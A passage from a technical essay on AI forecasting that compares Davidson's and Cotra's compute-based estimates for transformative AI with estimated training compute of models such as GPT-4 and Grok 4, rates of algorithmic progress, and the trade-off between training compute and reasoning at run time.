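The reviewer mainly objected to how Davidson combined the evidence for the gap. The comparisons with brains and with single games ignore that AI is much better at some tasks than others, so they give only lower bounds on the gap. The reviewer argued that averaging lower bounds makes no sense, and would use the largest instead. The reviewer also thought that improvement within one domain was the wrong kind of evidence, and that the extra compute needed for trial-and-error training might add to the spread among language tasks, for a total of more than eight orders of magnitude.

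Davidson had partly allowed for this by describing the brain comparisons as underestimates and raising his guesses from them before combining everything. But he also argued that a gap much above five OOMs is hard to reconcile with how IQ rises with brain size. The reviewer is right that a minimum of two OOMs is not evidence against a gap of eight.

But with a threshold of 1e36 and a gap of eight OOMs, automation would begin at 1e24 FLOP, less than developers had used by 2022. In his simulations, Davidson redrew any inputs implying that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research and development, which lowered the median gap to 3.3 OOMs. Anyone who accepts the reviewer's argument must therefore raise the threshold or credit the AI of 2022 with more ability than Davidson did. He acknowledged the first option in his best case for slow progress, where he suggests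 treating a large gap as a reason to expect a high threshold.

Other objections are that 1e36 is too high. The reviewer distrusted comparisons between brains and neural networks, and would not have been surprised if a network could match the brain with 1% as many connections. Under Chinchilla's rule, that would cut the compute for a brain-sized model by four OOMs. The commenter in *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future* who favours 1e32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms relies on intuition about recent progress. Reaching that figure would take about 2.3 more jumps the size of GPT-3 to GPT-4, which seemed to the commenter a reasonable distance. Davidson estimated that letting a trained model think for longer could lower the threshold by one to three OOMs, but he left this out of his central figure.

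The reviewer also thought that some new trick, such as an improvement on chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, might make full automation possible within a few years. Davidson's framework treats all such advances as a steady increase in effective compute. He found the specific arguments for a sudden jump unconvincing and gave about a 6% chance to one worth more than ten years of earlier progress. Largely because of this possibility, he added about ten percentage points to his probability that AI would go from performing 20% of tasks to 100% in under a year. He also acknowledged that the framework leaves out data and training environments, which might hold AI back even with plentiful compute.

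A more technical criticism is that Davidson calculates effective compute by multiplying physical compute by a single factor for better algorithms, whatever the size of the training run. The reviewer cited a comparison of two language model designs, the older LSTM and the transformer, in which the transformer's advantage grew with scale. If that pattern held from 1e24 to 1e36 FLOP, the advantage would grow by a further factor of about 150. Developers would then need much less physical compute to reach 1e36 effective FLOP than Davidson's method implies. The small difference between 2020 and 2022 algorithms would also hold only for training runs of the size at which researchers measured it.

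## How much compute have models used since 2023, on the scale of the older estimates?

The largest training run that Epoch AI listed in September 2026 was xAI's 2025 run for its language model Grok 4, which used about 5e26 FLOP, some 24 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 in 2023. With the 2020 algorithms that Cotra and Davidson assumed, training an equally capable model might have taken from about 1e28 FLOP to more than 1e31. Most of that uncertainty is about how much algorithms have improved since 2020, because researchers know much more precisely how many operations the run used.

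### Counting the operations

Developers of leading models often don't publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models trained on at least 1e25 FLOP and had given each estimate a confidence label. The table shows some of these models, along with Grok 4, which Epoch AI analysed separately.

| Model | Developer, year | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence label | Main basis |
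|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, 2023 | 2.1e25 | Low-precision | Chips and training time |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google, 2023 | 5.0e25 | Low-precision | Hardware details and test scores |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic, 2024 | 1.6e25 | Low-precision | Test scores |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI, 2024 | 3.8e25 | Low-precision | Test scores |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta, 2024 | 3.8e25 | High-precision | Model size and amount of data |
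| Grok-2 | xAI, 2024 | 3.0e25 | High-precision | Chips, training time and company statements |
| Grok-3 | xAI, 2025 | 4.6e26 | High-precision | Chips, training time and company statements |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic, 2025 | 3.4e25 | Low-precision | Training cost |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI, 2025 | 6.4e25 | Low-precision | Test scores |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic, 2025 | 1.5e26 | Speculative | Comparison with similar models |
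| Grok 4 | xAI, 2025 | about 5e26 | Not on the labelled list | Scaled up from Grok-3 |

The best estimates use the model size and amount of training text that developers publish. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, so 3.8e25 FLOP is enough to train a model with 405 billion parameters on about 16 trillion tokens.

Another method multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the training time. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* in the AI newsletter Transformer. To reach a total of 2.1e25 FLOP, each chip would have averaged about 1e14 FLOP per second, roughly a third of its top speed. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, at a cost of about $490 million, based on what was known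 about Grok-3 and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up. It warned that xAI's public statements are often vague.

If a developer publishes neither kind of information, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores. Using models whose compute is known, it fits a curve relating compute to the score on each test, then reads off the compute that would explain the new model's scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and occasionally by about five. The estimates are useful for tracking trends, but they are weak evidence about whether models now do more with a given amount of compute, because the method already assumes how performance depends on compute.

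Compute estimates based on test scores can be far off. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5, for example, is only three times its figure for GPT-4, but OpenAI's chief system architect, quoted in Glenn K. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, described the project as aiming for another "10x jump", which would mean about 2e26 FLOP. Epoch AI's later work also points to a higher figure. *The least understood driver of AI progress* says GPT-5 used about 1e26 FLOP, roughly a fifth as much as Grok 4, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 used more than GPT-5.

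*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) implies an even higher figure for GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues calculate that compute rose nearly 5,000-fold between Meta's Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 used 6.4e25 FLOP, that ratio would mean Meta trained Llama 2 on about 30 billion tokens, a tenth of what OpenAI used for the older GPT-3. They must therefore have assumed far more compute for GPT-4.5 than Epoch AI did. A figure of about 2e26 FLOP fits the other evidence best.

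### Why GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 six months after GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding, but probably took less compute to train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in how developers split compute between pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In post-training, developers refine it with selected examples and practice on particular tasks. Until about September 2024, most developers spent a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training.

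New ways of training models to reason then made post-training much more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that developers using these methods could match the old performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by cutting pre-training to $20 million and leaving post-training at $2 million.

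This doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't use the new methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks that would have taken more experiments and high-quality training tasks than OpenAI had time for while Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Chips were also scarce. An Epoch AI researcher told Transformer that a run of 1e27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 GPUs. According to Transformer, the run would probably have occupied about half of them for three months, when OpenAI also needed them to serve users and run experiments.

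The comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on all research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall. Cotra and Davidson also estimate the size of a single run, so the final run is the right figure to compare with theirs. But the final run may be a worse measure than it used to be of the compute behind a model's abilities, especially if a developer uses a larger model to write training data for a smaller one. Epoch AI was unsure whether to count the larger model's compute too.

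Other leading models besides GPT-5 had modest final training runs. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, while the compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. Judging progress only by the largest run would therefore overstate the compute behind most of the abilities that people saw in those years.

### What is known about 2026

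Epoch AI's September 2026 summary still lists Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known training run, but someone may have trained a larger model. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) notes that its database includes only models that developers have announced, often some time after training, and that some of those have no compute estimate. It projected that about ten notable models would pass 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027.

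Researchers have better information about how much computing power each company has than about the size of individual runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the totals for five leading developers. These totals combine research, training and serving users, so they don't show how large any single run was.

Much larger runs are possible. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data centre in December 2025 could perform over 20 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. That is more than 4e26 FLOP a month, so three months at one site would be enough for a run of over 1e27 FLOP. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 2.5e27 FLOP by mid-2026. The calculations below assume a run of 5e26 FLOP in 2026, the same size as Grok 4's, which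 could easily be too low by a factor of five.

### Converting to the older scale

If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls g-fold a year, then after n years:

effective compute = physical compute × g^n

For a 2025 run measured in 2020 algorithms, n is 5. For a 2026 run measured in 2022 algorithms, n is 4. The website for Davidson's model uses 2022 as its base year. The slowest of the table's three rates comes from Cotra, who assumed that compute requirements would halve every two to three years. The other two, 3-fold and 6-fold a year, are Epoch AI's main estimates.

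| Fall in compute needed | Gain, 2020 to 2025 | 5e26 run of 2025, in 2020 algorithms | Gain, 2022 to 2026 | Assumed 5e26 run of 2026, in 2022 algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half every 2.5 years | 4 | 2e27 | 3 | 1.5e27 |
| 3-fold a year | 243 | 1.2e29 | 81 | 4e28 |
| 6-fold a year | 7,776 | 3.9e30 | 1,296 | 6.5e29 |

The choice of rate changes the 2020 column by a factor of almost 2,000, far more than any plausible error in the estimate for Grok 4. On the older scale, 2e27 is below the 1e28 median of Cotra's lifetime anchor. At 3-fold a year, the run is about ten times that median, and at 6-fold it is past the 1e30 at which automation begins in Davidson's central case. The figures for 2026 are lower only because they count four years of progress instead of five. If the largest run of 2026 used 2.5e27 FLOP, they would all be five times higher.

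A later base year reduces the uncertainty because errors in the rate have less time to compound. Annual rates of 3-fold and 6-fold produce estimates that differ by a factor of 32 after five years and 16 after four. Forecasters can therefore compare a compute requirement with current models more reliably if they state it in terms of recent algorithms.

### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

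The 3-fold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of how well a model predicts the next word. The compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which is a 2.8-fold fall each year. The estimate covers only pre-training, so it leaves out improvements in post-training.

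A major weakness of their method is that it assumes every developer's software is equally good at any one time. Epoch AI reports that the economist Parker Whitfill, who has studied these estimates, argued that the estimated rate of progress could be as much as nine times slower without this assumption. Newer data also widened the interval around the original estimate to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

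The 6-fold figure is from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025. They combined results from 38 tests on 179 models into a single capability score, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k × log F + b

k is how much capability a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. Models in the same family of Meta's Llama models share a recipe but differ in size, so comparing them separates k from b. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, equivalent to using about 6 times as much compute each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

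The result is very sensitive to k. The estimate is 4-fold a year using the Llama 2 family and 20-fold using Llama 3.1, which has a lower k and so attributes less of the improvement to compute and more to algorithms. The full range is 1-fold to 50-fold, and the researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result. Their scores also include models trained to reason, so the estimate captures some post-training progress that the 2024 figure misses. A higher rate may therefore not mean that pre-training has improved faster.

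Two other kinds of evidence give estimates closer to 3-fold a year. Mertens and colleagues studied 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 and separated improvements that all developers shared from the advantages of particular companies. The shared improvements cut the compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the price of using models by about 3-fold a year, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. But this price can fall without any change in the compute needed to train the models.

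### Catching up is easier than going first

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten tests, the author measured how quickly the least compute used to reach that score fell. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by judgement was about 60-fold. The author's overall guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

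The results were very uneven, with compute falling only 2-fold a year at one score and about 30,000-fold at another. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1 and Grok-3, which had used unusually large amounts of compute for their abilities. When the author removed both, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell to 44-fold. The critic accepted that he had been wrong about this but still thought the estimate too high, because developers increasingly tailor models to well-known tests and reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to answering.

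Even if these figures were exact, they would be the wrong ones for the table, because they measure how little compute a developer needs to match an ability that someone has already achieved, which is easier than achieving it first. A smaller model can learn from a larger one's answers, a method called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier language model, BERT, for about 3% of the training compute. But distillation doesn't let a developer with the same compute go beyond the best existing model. To convert Grok 4's compute into its equivalent with 2020 algorithms, we need to know how much compute a 2020 developer would have needed to reach its level without an existing model to copy.

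At the catch-up rate of 60-fold a year for five years, Grok 4's training run would be equivalent to 4e35 FLOP, an absurd result that is within a factor of three of Davidson's threshold for automating all cognitive work. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives a single range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year. That range is reasonable for assessing the risk that small developers build dangerous models, but most of it doesn't apply to forecasts of when the leading developers will reach transformative AI.

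### Whether the gains depend on scale

All of these conversions, like Davidson's model, multiply by the same factor whatever the size of the run, an assumption his reviewer had already questioned. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with and without particular improvements. Most improvements gave gains of under 2-fold each, about the same at every size they tried. But the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew with the size of the run.

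They then extended the trend to a training run of about 1e22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023. Replacing LSTMs with transformers gave a 352-fold gain, using the Chinchilla ratio of data to parameters gave 3.7-fold, and everything else gave 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these make a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year.

The older estimates already assume transformers, which were invented in 2017, so the gain from switching from LSTMs should be left out. Without it, the gain from better algorithms is only about 10-fold. Better data might add another 3-fold and better ways of dividing text into tokens 1.7-fold, for a total of about 50-fold, though Gundlach and colleagues considered both additions highly uncertain. With a 50-fold gain, Grok 4's run would be equivalent to 2.4e28 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, a fifth of the estimate that assumes a 3-fold gain each year.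 The 50-fold figure is probably too low, because it stops in 2023, leaves out post-training, and is based on a much smaller run than Grok 4's, for which the Chinchilla gain would be larger.

The evidence for this view is also limited, because the researchers trained their LSTMs on less than 1e17 FLOP and had to extend the trend by about five orders of magnitude. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that the pattern could instead have arisen because researchers expected to have more compute and so looked for algorithms that work well at large scale. In that case, they might have found better algorithms for small runs if compute had stopped growing.

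Better data may explain much of the remaining progress. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that compared improvements in model design between GPT-2 and a recent open model, OLMo-2, with improvements in training text over a similar period, and found that better text contributed more. However, Davidson's requirement allows experts in 2020 two to five years to experiment, and in that time they might have discovered the Chinchilla ratio or learned to filter their data. The compute requirement would then already include some of these gains, and multiplying Grok 4's compute by them would count them twice.

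### How uncertain the conversion is

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, gives a best guess of 10-fold algorithmic progress a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Over five years, that interval would put Grok 4's run between 1.6e28 and 1.6e35 FLOP in 2020 algorithms. The upper end is hard to believe. The article describes even 10-fold a year as surprising, because it implies a million-fold gain in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which have fairly similar designs.

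A more plausible estimate uses the 3-fold annual rate, which has the most support for pre-training, and adds the one-off 10-fold gain that Epoch AI attributes to reasoning methods. The result is about 1.2e30 FLOP. The low estimate based on Gundlach and colleagues is about 50 times smaller, and a 10-fold annual rate gives 5e31, about 40 times larger. Grok 4 therefore probably used the equivalent of about 1e30 FLOP in 2020 algorithms, give or take more than one and a half orders of magnitude. That range runs from just above the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor to above the 1e31 median of her short-horizon anchor. Automation begins near the middle of the range in Davidson's central case, so it isn't possible to tell from the conversion alone whether the best models of 2025 had reached that point.

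## Does training compute still measure what is needed when models reason at run time?

Training compute still measures what it takes to build a model, but since late 2024 it has been a poorer guide to what the model can do. OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and its scores rise with the length of the chain. Developers can therefore reach the same score with a smaller training run if they use more computation on each answer. By published estimates, using 100 times as much compute at run time saves about one to two orders of magnitude of training compute. This lowers the training requirement, but the extra run-time computation is needed every time the model is used.

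### What changed, and how to count it

OpenAI built o1 by adding reinforcement learning to an ordinary language model. The model attempts a difficult problem, a program checks the answer, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. This suits mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. The training also taught models to make good use of much longer chains of reasoning, about 30 times longer in one example in Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). Developers have since trained models as agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a code editor to work through long tasks.

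A forecast should count the operations spent on reinforcement learning as training compute. That includes generating the text a model produces during this training, which came to about 2 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The reasoning and tool calls a finished model produces for a user are run-time compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, similarly distinguishes extra inference (running a model) in deployment from inference inside a company's training programme. If a new training method produces a more capable model with the same number of operations, the gain is algorithmic progress.

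Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* measures that gain by estimating how much more pre-training GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It uses the kind of curve Epoch uses to estimate undisclosed training runs. On GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Across three science and mathematics tests, and including Anthropic's Claude models, the estimates ranged from 1-fold to 100-fold, with about 10-fold in the middle.

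But the tenfold gain includes run-time compute. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its longer thinking mode and found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally, which would make each a roughly 3-fold gain. Converting Grok 4's run to 2020 algorithms gave about 1.2e30 FLOP with the whole tenfold gain. Counting only the 3-fold gain from training would give about 4e29 FLOP. Ord attributes even less of the gain to training, because most of o1's improvement came from longer chains of thought. The two contributions are hard to separate, since Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor even with the thinking mode off.

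### Exchanging training compute for run-time compute

The simplest way to substitute run-time compute for training compute is to ask a model for many answers and keep the best one. According to Davidson, OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a math problem and choosing one helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. A program that plays a board game can also search through more possible moves. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimated how much training compute several such methods could replace at the same performance.

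Other estimates are similar. Ord cites Epoch AI's work and a 2021 study of board games by Andy Jones for the rule that 1,000 times more run-time compute matches 100 times more training compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, also by Ord, gives a range of 0.5 to 1 OOM of pre-training for each OOM at run time. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), checks the rate on newer models. A model trained with a tenth of a larger model's compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match its GPQA score, while the larger model needed 111,300. That is 14 times as many tokens, or 1.2 OOMs, although MIRI gives the difference as 1.4. The last column of the table applies each rate to a hundredfold increase in run-time compute.

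| Source and kind of task | Extra run-time compute | Training compute saved | Saving for 100 times more run-time compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson: most language tasks | 1 to 2 OOMs | About 1 OOM | About 1 OOM |
| Villalobos and Atkinson: reasoning in steps, or tasks that divide into easier parts | 2 to 3 OOMs | About 2 OOMs | 1.3 to 2 OOMs |
| Villalobos and Atkinson: answers that are cheap to check | 5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 4 OOMs | 1 to 1.6 OOMs |
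| Jones and Epoch AI, as cited by Ord | 3 OOMs | 2 OOMs | 1.3 OOMs |
| Forethought | 1 OOM | 0.5 to 1 OOM | 1 to 2 OOMs |
| MIRI: science questions | 1.2 OOMs | 1 OOM | 1.7 OOMs |

Suppose that full automation takes 1e36 FLOP, as Davidson assumed, and that each copy of the model may use 100 times more compute at run time. If the extra run-time compute saves 1.3 OOMs of training compute, the training requirement falls to about 5e34 FLOP. A saving of one to two OOMs lowers it to between 1e35 and 1e34. If effective compute grows by 1.1 OOMs a year, as Crox estimates, a saving of 1.3 OOMs means the requirement is met a little over a year sooner. At Davidson's original rate of 0.4 OOM a year, it would be met more than three years sooner.

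A second hundredfold increase would probably save less. Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations of methods to save two or three OOMs in most cases, and did not expect more than three or four. When nobody can check every answer, the program that picks the best one makes mistakes, so extra attempts eventually stop helping. Extra thinking also does little for a model that lacks a fact or a specific skill. Even on mathematics problems with unlimited checking, scores levelled off. The largest savings in the table come from programming, where Villalobos and Atkinson extended their curve over twice the range of their data and said they had low confidence in the result. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* also describes returns that diminish outside a limited span, often a few OOMs.

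These 2023 rates are also limited as a guide to reasoning models, because Villalobos and Atkinson found too little data to measure how the benefits of chain of thought grow with its length. MIRI's check suggests that the rate still holds, but it covers only one set of science questions. Reasoning models also already use part of the hundredfold increase, since they write much longer chains than their predecessors did. A forecaster who infers the requirement from what these models can do would therefore double-count part of the gain by subtracting the full one to two OOMs.

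### How Davidson allowed for the exchange

Davidson expected run-time compute to be plentiful by the time anyone could train a system capable of full automation. He assumed each copy would need 1e16 FLOP per second with 2020 algorithms. If a training run of 1e36 FLOP takes about four months, or 1e7 seconds, the hardware must perform 1e29 FLOP per second. The same hardware could then run 10 trillion copies.

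So developers could stop at a smaller training run. The hardware for a run of 1e34 FLOP could power 100 billion copies at normal speed, or 1 billion if each got 100 times more compute to make up for its weaker training. A billion tireless workers would still far outnumber the tens of thousands of people who worked on the software of leading AI systems. He put this saving at one to three orders of magnitude, and including it brought his best-guess date forward by about five years.

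The saving in training compute depends on the training requirement being high. If full automation needed only 1e28 FLOP and each copy still used 1e16 FLOP per second, the training hardware could run 100,000 copies, or 1,000 if each copy used a hundred times as much compute. Davidson warned that below about 1e28 FLOP there may be too few copies to speed up research much. Forecasters who favour a low training requirement should expect a smaller saving than he did.

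Run-time compute is not yet plentiful. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, capacity for running agents has grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. But a company that gives every user 100 times more run-time compute can serve far fewer users.

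### How much compute reinforcement learning uses

Developers rarely publish this figure. Most of the numbers below come from Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025). The Grok 4 comparison is Ord's reading of a chart that xAI showed at the model's launch.

| Model | Developer | Reinforcement learning compute | Compared with pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | Microsoft | Under 1e20 FLOP | Under 0.01% |
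| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Nvidia | About 1e23 FLOP | Under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | About 6e23 FLOP | About 20% |
| o3 | OpenAI | 10 times o1's, total unknown | Probably well below pre-training |
| Grok 4 | xAI | Not published | About equal |

The two smallest figures are a poor guide to how much compute the best models need. Microsoft and Nvidia first trained their models on worked solutions, many of them written by stronger reasoning models, which means much of the learning happened outside the training that these figures cover.

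Scaling up reinforcement learning added little to total training compute as long as it started from a tiny base. If the tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from o1 to o3 raised the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute, as in Ord's illustration, OpenAI got the improvement with less than a tenth more compute. After Grok 4, with pre-training and reinforcement learning at one unit each, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times as much.

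Ord also argues that the returns to reinforcement learning are poor. OpenAI published two charts of o1's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Multiplying run-time compute by 100 raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while multiplying reinforcement-learning compute by 100 raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times more run-time compute takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Ord combined this with Jones's exchange rate and concluded that matching a hundredfold increase in pre-training, the usual step between GPT generations, would take about a million times more reinforcement learning. He estimated that by October 2025 developers had already increased reinforcement learning a million-fold while at most doubling their total training cost, but doing so again would multiply that cost by a million.

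Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that adding compute at run time is often more efficient than adding it in training, but disputes the size of Ord's figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and there are few points for estimating a slope. Better methods can also change the slope. In a separate study, one training method gained more than twice as much as another common method from the same increase in compute, though at a far smaller scale than o1.

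If leading developers doubled the slope in the same way, a GPT-sized step would take 1,000 times more reinforcement learning instead of a million times more. From Grok 4's starting point, that would still mean about 500 times more total training compute, which would take four to five years at the current growth rate of about 4-fold a year. Under either slope, reinforcement learning can no longer grow much faster than training compute as a whole, so Ord's exact figure matters less than it seems. Epoch AI predicted this slowdown in 2025 and added that developers might also run short of suitable problems or find that the skills learned do not carry over to work that is harder to check. Transformer reports that post-training costs are becoming comparable with pre-training costs.

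### A lower requirement or a new cost?

Reasoning can be seen as a one-time gain, in which case a forecaster lowers the training requirement by about one order of magnitude and then returns to the old trend. It can also be seen as moving cost from training to use. Ord points out that a company pays for training once, however many people use the model, but pays for longer reasoning with every use. If the best results take 30 times more computation per answer, each answer costs 30 times more to serve.

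Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about 3-fold in eight months, a rate of about 5-fold a year. Epoch AI puts the general trend very roughly at 5-fold to 10-fold a year, as companies train smaller models on the reasoning of larger ones, shorten the reasoning and buy better chips. It also warns that small models trained this way tend to do better on tests than on real work, so costs may be falling more slowly than this.

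This makes the extra run-time compute temporary for each ability, but the most advanced work may always need a lot of it, because each new generation of models takes on longer tasks with more steps. Companies with many users also have a reason to spend more on training and less on running their models. Villalobos and Atkinson give the example of 300 million people who each request 1,000 tokens a day. Serving them for a year takes about ten times as much compute as training an efficient model the size of GPT-3. A developer with that many users would save money by training a small model for longer than usual, because each answer would then be cheaper. So the smallest training run that could produce transformative AI may be much smaller than the one a company would choose.

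The gain is also uneven. Reasoning brought almost no improvement on about 10% of the tests that Epoch AI examined, and little on creative writing or on guessing where a photograph was taken. Villalobos and Atkinson expected few economically important tasks to have answers that are easy to check, though they named hacking and chip design as possible exceptions. Full automation includes the tasks that benefit least, so reasoning should lower the compute needed to automate the first tasks more than it lowers Davidson's threshold for automating all of them.

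### What a task costs

*Scaling inference* reports that when OpenAI announced o3 at the end of 2024, running it at its highest setting cost about $3,000 per puzzle on ARC-AGI, a test of visual reasoning. o3 scored 88%, compared with 75% for an average person paid to do such puzzles online. It could do the task, but no company would have saved money by using it instead of paying people.

Davidson's threshold leaves out run-time costs. At his chip prices, a copy that needs 1e16 FLOP per second would cost $100 an hour. With 100 times more run-time compute, it would cost $10,000 an hour, more than almost any professional charges. If costs fall 5-fold to 10-fold a year, the price returns to $100 after two to three years. The extra run-time compute lowers the training requirement by one to two orders of magnitude, which saves one or two years at recent growth rates. For ordinary work, the wait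 for lower prices could therefore cancel out the time saved.

For valuable work the wait is shorter. Epoch AI imagines an AI that can copy the web interface of a complex economic model, but at a cost of $50,000. If a human team would charge $5,000, the AI becomes competitive after about a year at the faster rate and about 17 months at the slower one. A company that wants to speed up its own AI research may not wait at all, since it needs far fewer copies of the model than a product with millions of users and gains more from each. Villalobos and Atkinson suggested in 2023 that AI companies might keep the models that need the most compute for internal use.

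## What follows from training runs passing the human-lifetime anchor?

Developers passed the lifetime anchor between 2022 and 2025, depending on which version of the figure one uses. Cotra derived this anchor from the operations a brain performs while growing up, and gave it only 5% of her probability. If forecasters rule out the amounts of compute that developers have already tried, her median requirement rises from 1e35 FLOP to at most a few times 1e36. If they also account for what the resulting models can do, the median can fall below 1e34. Whether it rises or falls depends on how much one can infer from current models' abilities about how much more compute is needed.

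### When developers passed it

The date when training runs pass the human-lifetime anchor depends on whether the anchor includes Cotra's 1,000-fold allowance for the inefficiency of 2020 methods, and on whether one counts physical or effective compute.

| Version of the anchor | Scale | A run above it |
|---|---|---|
| 1e24 FLOP, the brain's own computation | Physical compute | PaLM, 2022 (2.5e24) |
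| 1e27 FLOP, with the 1,000-fold allowance | Physical compute | None known; Grok 4 reached about half in 2025 |
| 1e27 FLOP, with the 1,000-fold allowance | Effective compute, 2020 algorithms | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 2023 (about 1.4e27) |
| 1e28 FLOP, after removing low values | Effective compute, 2020 algorithms | Grok-3, 2025 (about 1.1e29) |

The last two rows assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At the much slower rate that Cotra expected, even Grok 4 falls short of 1e28.

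Effective compute is the right measure for testing her hypothesis, because she stated it for 2020 algorithms. Comparing physical compute with 1e24 operations shows whether current methods learn as much per operation as a brain does. PaLM's training took more operations than a brain performs by adulthood, yet PaLM could do far less than an adult, so Google's methods in 2022 were less efficient than the brain, as she had assumed. At 3-fold a year, algorithmic progress cancels a 1,000-fold allowance for that inefficiency in a little over six years. If the allowance was right, a developer in 2026 would need only about as much physical compute as a brain uses by adulthood, and dozens of models have been trained with more.

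Passing the median still rules out only half of the hypothesis's probability distribution. Cotra gave the allowance a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, with a long tail towards higher values in case 1,000-fold was far too little.

### Removing the amounts already tried

Cotra removed the probability assigned to training runs that companies could already afford and rescaled the rest. Forecasters can now do the same with a much higher cut-off.

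A simplified version of her distribution shows the effect. It treats the requirement under each anchor as normally distributed on a log scale, centred on her median for that anchor, with a standard deviation of three OOMs. It keeps her weights and puts the remaining 10% of the probability above all the anchors. Her own distributions have more complicated shapes, but this version has a median of 1e35 FLOP, the same figure Davidson took from her report.

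| Cut-off (2020 algorithms) | Reason for choosing it | Probability removed | New median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0% | 1e35 |
| 1e27 | Lifetime median before she removed low values | 4% | 2e35 |
| 1e28 | Lifetime median afterwards | 6% | 3e35 |
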